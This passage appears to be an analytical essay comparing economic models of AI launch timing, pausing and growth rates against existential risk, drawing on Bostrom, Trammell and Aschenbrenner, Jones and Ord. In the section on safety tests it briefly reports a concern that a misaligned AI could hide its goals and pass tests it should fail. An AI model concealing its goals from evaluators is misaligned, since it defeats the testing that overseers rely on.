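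In this model, a planner who always cares about the people then alive does eventually launch. Another commenter worried that such a planner would postpone the launch forever, since each new generation also has decades left to live. But the target risk stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls, so a planner who redoes the calculation after a year finds the remaining wait a year shorter.

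### Discounting, better lives and caution

Discounting lengthens the best wait when superintelligence brings only longer life. Most of the extra years lie centuries away, so discounting reduces their value much more than it reduces the loss from dying soon. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With progress of 1 percent a year, it raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

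If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the 11.3 years fall to 6.7. But even an infinitely good life would not justify every level of risk, because a planner who can get the same life later at lower risk still has a reason to wait. In this example, an immediate launch can be best only if the risk is 34 percent or lower, which is Binder's threshold again, with the background hazard equal to mortality plus the discount rate. When the benefit is this large, discounting instead favours launching sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for a better life.

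Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value extra years of life. (Jones's γ measures how people value extra consumption, so the two numbers are not comparable.) The 6.7 years become 8.4, and the planner still accepts a 21 percent risk at launch that everyone dies.

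### Moving quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, the launch risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the rate to change once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but haven't yet deployed it widely. Until then, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress is rapid at first and slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

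In one scenario, the system is five years away and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls by 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for one year, 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk today is 50 percent, it will be 30 percent when the system arrives, and the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years and launch when the risk is 15 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months.

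These durations look more precise than they are. The 3.6-month pause ends exactly when the first burst does, and the 1.3-year pause ends with the second phase. Both values recur throughout Bostrom's results because a sudden drop in the rate of progress often makes further waiting unattractive. The schedule is an assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make such a system safe.

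Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the years before the system exists. With a risk of 20 percent today, the best plan in the same scenario is to skip the five years, obtain the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan has a risk at launch of 10.5 percent, compared with 8.2 percent if the system arrives on schedule. The planner accepts the extra danger because the launch comes four years earlier, so fewer people die of other causes before it. The result depends on the burst being just as productive without five years of preparation. If the risk today is 80 percent or more, the planner no longer wants to speed up development.

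Anthropic has announced a much shorter waiting period at roughly this stage. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models for 14 days after training it. The commitment doesn't delay the model's release. Häggström finds it wholly inadequate. Even at the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenario, two weeks of safety work would reduce the launch risk by less than a twentieth.

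### Letting tests decide

A planner who doesn't know the launch risk can do better by responding to safety tests than by fixing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, the planner updates the risk estimate and decides whether to launch or continue.

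If the system already exists, the planner's average estimate of the risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. One test therefore separates terrible systems from moderately dangerous ones but does little to show whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent.

Tests can shorten or lengthen the wait. In the scenario where the system is five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In a scenario where the system exists from the start, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The planner is better off in both cases because safer systems launch sooner and more dangerous ones launch later.

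The gain depends on decision-makers being willing to act on a failed test, and on dangerous systems failing as often as the model assumes. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* points to growing evidence that AI systems recognise aspects of their own situation, which could lead a misaligned system to hide its goals. A system that hid its goals would pass tests it should fail, making the planner more confident without good reason.

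### People who do not exist yet

The most common objection to Bostrom's analysis is that it counts only people alive today. Häggström argues that many of those people care about future generations, so a calculation based on their own years of life misrepresents what they want. Several LessWrong commenters made the same point, and one compared the approach to advising someone who is indifferent to killing others. Bostrom replied that the paper isolates one part of a complicated moral question and does not present his all-things-considered view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

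A modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The commenter who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would use the hazard of extinction in Binder's rule. If that hazard were 0.1 percent a year, the planner would wait about 30 years.

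So the gap between 8 months and 30 years comes almost entirely from what each model counts as the background hazard, rather than from different beliefs about AI. In Bostrom's model, every death before the launch is a loss caused by waiting, whereas in Binder's, humanity continues as long as children replace the people who die.

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. This justifies making the calculation but leaves open who may act on it, and people of different ages and incomes have reason to disagree.

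### Who gains and who loses

The number of years people have left averages 40 but varies widely. If the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want a launch now, and should want one at any risk up to 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait four years, until the risk is 13 percent. Poor and sick people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

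That conclusion depends on what makes a person badly off. If a life is complete at about 70, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people value old age less because it now brings illness and loneliness. His position has some support from a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

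Bostrom also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine, and one commenter suggested that perhaps only billionaires would. If one person in a hundred gained a 1,400-year life expectancy and everyone else kept the present 40 years, the average would be 54 years. The risk threshold for launching now rather than never would drop from 97 to 25 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others but leaves the question outside the paper's scope.

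The losses may also be unequal. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would then approve of certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it leaves survivors and a 97 percent risk of extinction probably leaves none. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that killing 97 percent creates extreme inequality between the victims and the survivors. These are reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the calculation that produced the 97 percent includes neither of them.

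### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, people would lose less by waiting. For an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years if people could expect 80 more years without it instead of 40. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait might carry no more risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

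The commenter DaystarEld accepted this reasoning but objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The paper varies the speed of safety research in detail but covers longer lives without superintelligence only as a separate scenario. DaystarEld argued that the main results therefore assume the chance is close to zero. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them) would justify a slower pace. But technical progress on longevity has been slow, and very few people choose cryonics even though it may already work. Bostrom added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which is another reason to place any pause as late as possible. His reply gives no probability, so it does not answer DaystarEld's objection.

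### Pauses that do not make the launch safer

Both models assume that the launch risk falls during a delay, but it might not fall during a real pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to military programmes. Computing power might keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. In the formulas, such effects make the launch risk fall more slowly or even rise. A pause could also add to the background hazard, since AI systems already in use remain dangerous during the pause, as they do in Gan's model.

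A temporary ban might also become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably lead to long stagnation. For someone who regards never building superintelligence as a catastrophe, this possibility is one more background hazard. If each year of waiting carried a 1 percent chance of losing the opportunity for good, the 30-year wait in Binder's example would shrink to 7 years.

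One commenter responded that Bostrom's list mostly describes failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also halt work on hardware and algorithms and last until there was agreement on safety. Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a leading developer pausing only while it stays ahead, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is too short for most of the waits in these models.

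### What would justify waiting for decades

A long delay is best when the background hazard is low and the launch risk is high but keeps falling for decades. The length of the best delay is a poor guide to how much it improves the chance of success. With an initial risk of 20 percent and an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 79 years if safety progress is 1 percent a year, and 30 years if it is 10 percent. The 79-year delay raises the overall chance of success only from 80 to 84 percent, while the 30-year delay raises it to 96 percent.

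For people alive today, the background hazard would have to fall a long way before a much longer wait was worthwhile. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists, carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe and becomes safer quickly at first, then slowly. At present death rates and a discount rate of 3 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years. It would be 18 years if medicine had already reduced mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, and 34 years if the discount rate were also lowered to 1.5 percent. Lower mortality would still leave the danger of nuclear war or global collapse during the wait. Bostrom told commenters that if people could become "both individually and collectively safe", even their own interests would favour a much slower pace.

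## Risk from what exists and risk from each advance: how speed changes the total

The planners in Binder's and Bostrom's models wait because researchers make the launch safer in the meantime. Even without that improvement, the pace of development could change the total risk. Faster progress shortens the time the world spends with dangerous technology, but it may also make each advance more dangerous, because more new technologies arrive at once. To isolate these effects, we can assume that safety policy and safety knowledge are the same at any pace.

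### Adding up risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. In their simplest model, the world has a technology level A that rises over time, and the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on that level. A represents everything people know how to do, including how to make vaccines and how to engineer viruses, so a higher level can be more or less dangerous than a lower one.

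Cumulative hazard is normally a sum over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn it into a sum over technology levels, by multiplying the hazard rate at each level by the time the world spends there. If technology advances at speed v (the letter no longer stands for the value of life), a small advance dA takes dA/v years, so

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/v) dA.

Because speed appears only in the denominator, doubling the speed through any range of levels halves the cumulative hazard from that range, however dangerous those levels are.

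Suppose the world must pass through five levels before it becomes safe, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year. If each level lasts 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.44 and the probability of catastrophe is 36 percent. If each lasts 10 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.22 and the probability is 20 percent.

The faster world is nevertheless more dangerous at first. After 30 years it has passed through the worst level, and its cumulative risk is 15 percent, compared with 7 percent in the slower world. The two totals are equal after 50 years, when the faster world reaches safety and the slower one is still halfway through its worst level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who present this model, point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, although people usually argue for slowing down for the sake of the distant future.

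The gain from moving faster can be small. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and is rising by 2 percent a year. A sudden leap that puts technology ten years ahead removes those ten years of hazard. This lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raises the chance of long-run survival by about 1 percent of its previous value.

The effect of a pause depends on what happens after it. Suppose the slower world in the five-level example stops for ten years at the end of its first level, where the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If development then resumes at the old pace, every later level arrives ten years late, and the pause adds 0.01 to the total. If development instead catches up with its old schedule, the world spends ten more years at the first level and ten fewer at the second, where the hazard is 0.5 percent a year, so the total falls by 0.04. Under pure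 state risk, then, a sudden leap after a pause would help. Such a leap, which Bostrom counts as a danger, does harm only if the advances themselves carry risk, and carry more of it when they come quickly.

### Standing still

If development stops, the world stays at its current level, and any positive hazard there eventually ends in catastrophe, even if continuing would have led to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialisation and biological dangers again. If each replay carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of surviving would be 35 percent after ten replays and 1 percent after 44.

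The argument works only if a hazard is already present. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks". Natural dangers are too small to matter much here, so almost all the danger of stagnation comes from what people have already built.

Risk also accumulates slowly during a standstill. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it reaches 1 percent after ten years and 50 percent after almost 700. The certainty of eventual catastrophe is therefore a strong argument against freezing technology permanently, but a weak one against pausing for a few years.

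If progress is too slow, catastrophe can be certain eventually, just as it would be with no progress. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year divided by the technology level, which starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 every year. The hazard then falls as 1/(100 + t), the earlier example of a decline too slow for indefinite survival. If the level instead grows by 1 percent a year, it rises at the same speed at first but then accelerates. The total hazard over all time is then 1, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 37 percent. With growth of 2 percent a year, the chance is 61 percent. Only a permanent acceleration can make this difference, because a temporary one removes a finite amount of hazard and the total remains infinite.

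If the hazard never falls towards zero on any path, catastrophe is certain at every speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that acceleration can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Suppose today's technology has a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and the next level has a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year. A world that moves to the next level immediately has a life expectancy of 100 years. Waiting 50 years first raises that to 144 years, and never moving raises it to 1,000. Catastrophe is certain in all three worlds, but hardly anyone would consider them equally good.

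### When the advances are dangerous

Under state risk it isn't surprising that leaving a dangerous level sooner is safer. But the danger may come from the act of discovery, as when a virology laboratory runs a new experiment or a company builds an AI whose effects are unknown and immediate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore also consider a hazard rate that rises with the speed of progress:

δ = k × v^ζ.

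Here k sets the overall level of danger, and ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. In the full model k can also vary with the technology level, so that later advances may be more or less dangerous than earlier ones. Since each level takes 1/v years, the cumulative hazard per level is

k × v^ζ × 1/v = k × v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is below 1, acceleration lowers the total. The hazard per year rises, but by less than the time at each level falls. If ζ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and speed makes no difference. If ζ is above 1, acceleration raises the total. Doubling the speed reduces the risk per level by 29 percent when ζ is 0.5, and doubles it when ζ is 2. (If richer societies spend more on safety, acceleration can lower the total even for some values of ζ above 1.)

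ζ describes whether new technologies are more dangerous together or one after another. If a laboratory is dangerous mainly because it keeps live viruses, running twice as many experiments adds little to the yearly hazard, and ζ is close to zero. If every experiment has its own independent chance of disaster, ζ is 1. A value near 2 would fit accidents that arise when two unfamiliar systems interact. Ten new AI systems form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number in use at once roughly quadruples the possible sources of such accidents. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave ζ as a free parameter and conclude that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on step risk.

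### Russian roulette

The case where ζ equals 1 corresponds to the "Russian roulette" model that Jones (2013) set out in *Life and Growth*, a paper published in its final form in 2016. One generation lives in each period and decides whether to do research. With a small probability π, the research causes a disaster that kills that generation. Otherwise consumption rises by a fraction g. A generation that does no research keeps its present consumption and faces no risk. To a close approximation, research is worthwhile as long as

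g > π/(1 − π) × (value of a year of life, in years of consumption).

Suppose each successful idea raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 0.1 percent risk of disaster. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's later work on AI, an idea needs to raise consumption by only 0.6 percent to be worth the risk. But the value of a year of life rises as people get richer. If the curvature of utility is 2, research stops being worthwhile after 55 successful ideas, when consumption has roughly tripled. The total risk from those 55 ideas is 5 percent, whether they take 55 years or five.

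Growth also ends eventually under log utility. If the curvature of utility is below 1, the value of life rises no faster than consumption, and research either never starts or continues forever.

In Jones's model the disaster kills a generation, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it as the end of civilisation. In their version, equal proportional increases in technology carry equal risk. If each doubling adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 69 doublings. That takes about 2,400 years if technology grows by 2 percent a year, and 480 years if it grows by 10 percent. Faster growth doesn't change the total risk incurred in reaching a given level of technology, but if the doublings never stop, it makes catastrophe likely sooner.

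In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord explains why an earlier date for a catastrophe matters even when its probability stays the same. He considers a burst of progress that puts every part of civilisation a year ahead of schedule. If humanity ends on a fixed external date, such as when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final, probably much higher, quality. If humanity ends because of something it discovers, that discovery also comes a year sooner, and nothing replaces the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but leaves them with one fewer song.

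Ord connects these possibilities to state risk and step risk. A world that jumps a year ahead escapes the hazard of the skipped year if the risk is a state risk, but faces the same danger in less time if it is a step risk. In the second case, acceleration doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, but it is still unfavourable if people value the years before the catastrophe.

Ord does not conclude that progress is harmful. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, replacing a present year with a final one adds the value of nine present years, while losing a year outright takes away the value of one. Advancing progress would then break even if the chance that an external event will end humanity were 10 percent, and would be worthwhile at any higher chance.

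### Slowing down and stopping

If all the danger comes from making advances, a world that makes none is perfectly safe. Making them slowly only delays the danger, because a slow world eventually makes the same advances as a fast one unless it stops.

Suppose ten advances lie ahead, and at the current pace each adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. The total hazard is then 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. Stopping after the third advance reduces that chance to 6 percent. Taking all ten at half the current pace leaves the chance at 18 percent if ζ is 1, lowers it to 10 percent if ζ is 2, and raises it to 25 percent if ζ is 0.5. In that last case, slowing further would raise the total risk further, although stopping altogether would remove the remaining risk.

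Slower progress can still look safer over a fixed period. If the ten advances would take a century at the current pace, a world moving half as fast makes only five of them in that time. With ζ at 1, its risk for the century is 10 percent instead of 18, but the other five advances, and their risk, come in the next century.

This distinction matters for proposals to delay AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development enough for the world to prepare. If the step to superintelligence carries the same risk whenever and however quickly it happens, delay by itself does not reduce the total risk. The case for delay therefore depends on people using the extra time to gain safety knowledge, and on that knowledge making the step less dangerous.

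### The safest speed

AI development probably involves both kinds of risk. If existing technology adds a state hazard of h a year, the cumulative hazard per level is

h/v + k × v^(ζ−1).

The state part falls as development speeds up. If ζ is above 1, the step part rises with speed, so some intermediate pace gives the lowest total. Suppose ζ is 2, h is 0.01 and k is 0.04, and the world becomes safe after ten levels.

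| Levels a year | State risk per level | Step risk per level | Total per level | Years to safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 80 | 57 percent |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 40 | 39 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 | 33 percent |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 10 | 39 percent |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.085 | 5 | 57 percent |

The safest speed is half a level a year. Moving twice or half as fast raises the cumulative hazard by a quarter, and moving four times or a quarter as fast more than doubles it. For any ζ above 1, the safest speed satisfies

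v^ζ = h/(k(ζ − 1)).

When ζ is 2, the safest speed is the square root of h/k. If ζ is 1 or less, no finite speed is safest, because going faster always reduces the state part without increasing the step part.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* centres on this kind of trade-off. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from the introduction quoted by 2PM, they explain that this rate can be finite if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1), but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

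The safest rate can be positive but very low. If the state hazard in the example were 0.0001 a year instead of 0.01, the safest speed would be one level every 20 years. With no state hazard, it would be zero. Some state risk is therefore not enough to support the claim that the safest rate may easily be high. The abstract bases that claim on two further effects of growth: technology can supply solutions to existing dangers, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

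In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival as long as growth is below the safest rate. The dilemma that Jones's planner faces, in which growth endangers lives, arises only above that rate. Whether AI companies are now above or below it depends on h, k and ζ, whose values the model does not specify.

Ord mentions another reason an intermediate pace might be best. Some people think the world is most stable when the economy grows by a steady 3 to 5 percent a year. If so, faster growth would be good for a world growing at 2 percent and might be bad for one growing at 5 percent.

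The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk over 18 months shows how much the total risk depends on these assumptions. The next table uses that figure for full speed and shows what the risk would be if the same progress took three years or nine months, with safety knowledge fixed.

| Source of the danger | Three years | 18 months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state risk | 94 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
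| Half state risk, half step risk with ζ = 1 | 88 percent | 75 percent | 65 percent |
| All step risk with ζ = 1 | 75 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Half state risk, half step risk with ζ = 2 | 82 percent | 75 percent | 82 percent |
| All step risk with ζ = 2 | 50 percent | 75 percent | 94 percent |

Step risk in Gan's model depends only on the capability gained, so its ζ is 1. Slower development then can't reduce total risk unless safety improves during the extra time. Someone who expects a slowdown to help even without better safety methods must believe that ζ is above 1 and that step risk is a large enough share of the danger.

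### If the danger lies at one threshold

Suppose almost all the risk comes from a single step, as in MIRI's argument about the first critical try. The cumulative hazard is then the background hazard before the step plus the hazard from the step itself. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, reaching the step ten years sooner lowers the total by 0.01. That reduction is small if the step carries a 20 percent risk, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.22. The pace of development matters much more if it changes the risk of the step.

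Bostrom makes an argument of this kind about computer hardware in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group, he considers the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI itself, so arriving sooner brings little benefit. He also expects better hardware to make the step more dangerous. Developers with more computing power can rely on brute force and need less understanding of what they build. Spare hardware could let a new system improve very quickly, leaving people less time to respond. Cheap computing also allows smaller projects to compete, and they may be less careful.

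The same summary includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, something probably destroys civilisations at about our stage. AI is unlikely to be the cause, because an AI that took over and spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. The danger would then have to come from something else, possibly before advanced AI arrives, and Bostrom's estimate of the other risks would be too low.

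Participants in the reading group raised several doubts. An AI could destroy its makers without spreading into space, so the silence does not rule out AI as the filter. One commenter thought that the known risks combined are not deadly enough to account for much of the filter, which makes it more likely that humanity has already passed it. Another suggested that the hard step was the origin of cellular life.

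Even if the filter lies ahead, it does not follow that haste would help. The unknown danger might be a state risk, in which case a faster transition to safe AI could shorten our exposure to it. It might equally be a discovery that every civilisation eventually makes, and faster research would then bring it closer. One commenter proposed putting resources into self-replicating space robots in particular, because they would let something of humanity survive whichever other technology turned out to be fatal.

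### Speeding up one technology

The result that acceleration reduces state risk holds only when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in 10 years, a complete defence against it will arrive in 20, and the hazard rate in between is 1 percent a year.

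| Change in pace | AI arrives | Defence arrives | Years of exposure | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Only AI twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 20 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Everything half as fast | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Only AI half as fast | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing everything doubles the cumulative hazard. Slowing only AI by the same factor eliminates it, as would speeding up only the defence.

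Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case, in which other technology makes the world more dangerous while protective policies and tools improve at a rate that doesn't depend on it. The hazard rate is proportional to the technology level divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all future years is finite. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and eventual catastrophe is certain. When the hazard starts at 1 percent a year, the chance of eventual catastrophe on the slower path is 2 percent. On the faster path, the risk over the first century is still only 17 percent.

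Ord calls the alternative "differential progress", meaning faster progress in some areas relative to others. He warns that people who defend progress in general may dislike its implications. If speeding up everything is harmful but speeding up certain parts is beneficial, then speeding up only the other parts must be even more harmful than speeding up everything. The parts worth speeding up might be moral and institutional progress, and there might even be a case for delaying science, technology and economic growth.

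An AI company that accelerates its own research does not speed up every technology equally, so the general result does not by itself support that acceleration. The company could argue that its AI also speeds up work on defences against AI, pandemics and war. In the example above, if AI arrived five years sooner, the defence would also have to arrive at least five years sooner to keep the total risk from rising.

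## The existential-risk Kuznets curve

The examples so far keep safety policy the same while technology advances. But people may become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. The hazard rate could then rise while a society is relatively poor and fall once it can afford precautions, a path that economists call an existential-risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth could then reduce total risk in another way. This depends on somebody paying for safety, and competition among the companies and countries that create the danger could discourage them from doing so.

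### From pollution to extinction

The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Later economists proposed the same inverted U for pollution. Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) explains how it could result from sensible choices. A poor society uses dirty but productive methods because it badly needs the output. As people get richer, extra output matters less to them, and eventually they give some of it up for cleaner air. In Stokey's model, pollution rises with the economy until that point and then falls sharply.

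Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft applied this reasoning to human survival. Pollution in Stokey's model makes each year somewhat worse, whereas an existential catastrophe ends everything. The draft therefore puts the danger into a hazard rate, which is proportional to

C^ε / Z^β,

where C is total consumption and Z is total spending on safety goods, such as locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and safety lowers it. Totals matter here, rather than amounts per person, because the severity of a nuclear winter depends on how many weapons exist in all.

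If consumption and safety spending both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). When β is larger than ε, growth lowers the hazard even if the share of resources going to safety stays the same. When ε is slightly larger than β, growth raises the hazard unless people shift resources towards safety. In Aschenbrenner's model they do so as they get richer, which produces the inverted U. When ε is much larger than β, shifting resources cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe.

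Aschenbrenner offered the curve as an explanation for the "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. The idea is that humanity is passing through a brief, unusually dangerous period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to protect itself. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be an example of a richer society turning towards safety.

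Trammell later joined Aschenbrenner as co-author. Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues (2024) assessed their paper in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research. The paper's December 2024 version replaces the original model with a simpler one.

### When the planner starts to buy safety

In the newer model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner solve in full, the technology level A is the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. A planner lets people consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety. This sacrifice may be direct spending, for example on detecting pandemics, or output lost because the planner bans dangerous methods. Consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard rate is

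δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. If technology rises by 1 percent, the hazard rises by α percent. If the planner cuts consumption by 1 percent, it falls by about β percent. Better technology therefore always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that keeps its consumption constant and devotes all further growth to safety can lower the hazard. If β were smaller than α, even this would not lower the hazard, and people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

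The planner decides whether to spend on safety by comparing two effects of giving up 1 percent of consumption. People lose a little utility this year, and the chance of losing the entire future falls slightly. When A is low, the lost consumption matters a lot, the hazard is small and the future is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety. As A grows, all three change in favour of safety, and the planner starts to spend once the two effects are equal.

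The simulation sets γ at 1.5, growth and the discount rate at 2 percent a year, α at 1 and β at 2. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose δ̄ so that today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. With these numbers, giving up 1 percent of consumption in 1949 would have cost about 30 times as much as the added safety was worth. Today the cost would be a little over twice the benefit. Cost and benefit become equal about 25 years from now, when the hazard peaks.

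| Date in the simulation | Consumption (today = 1) | Share given up for safety | Hazard rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.2 | None | 0.02 percent |
| Today | 1 | None | 0.11 percent |
| In 25 years | 1.7 | None | 0.18 percent |
| In 75 years | 2.4 | 46 percent | 0.14 percent |
| In 125 years | 3.5 | 71 percent | 0.11 percent |

The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. More than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, because the hazard then takes roughly 140 years to halve. Even this slow decline requires enormous sacrifices. A century after the peak, people could more than triple their consumption if they stopped paying for safety.

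The planner spends nothing on safety before the peak because of the particular formula used here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the first small sacrifice were extremely effective, the planner would make it early, and safety spending and the hazard could rise together for a time. The hazard would still decline in the long run.

### Why survival depends on the curvature of utility

Once the planner has started to buy safety, the costs and benefits must stay equal at the margin. A 1 percent rise in consumption adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β percent, which costs βδV, where V is the value of the future. The best policy therefore keeps

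δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV).

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does V. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially and the hazard falls with it, which makes the total area under the hazard curve finite. If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) stays at 1 while V grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls only as 1/t, too slowly for the area to be finite. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ) and the hazard settles at a positive level.

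| Curvature γ | Long-run hazard, with the simulation's other numbers | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5 percent a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls as 1/t | Zero |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4 percent of its level each year | Positive |
| 3 | Falls by 1 percent of its level each year | Positive |

The discount rate does not affect this threshold. If γ is above 1, even a planner who cares little about the distant future eventually makes the world safe, because utility approaches a ceiling and more consumption adds little. In Jones's models, the same ceiling makes a rich planner reluctant to gamble on AI.

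A γ above 1 is not enough for indefinite survival if growth is too slow. If technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, and the simulation's other values stayed the same, k would have to be greater than 5 for there to be any chance of it.

### What faster growth adds

In this simulation, the sudden ten-year leap in technology described earlier raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

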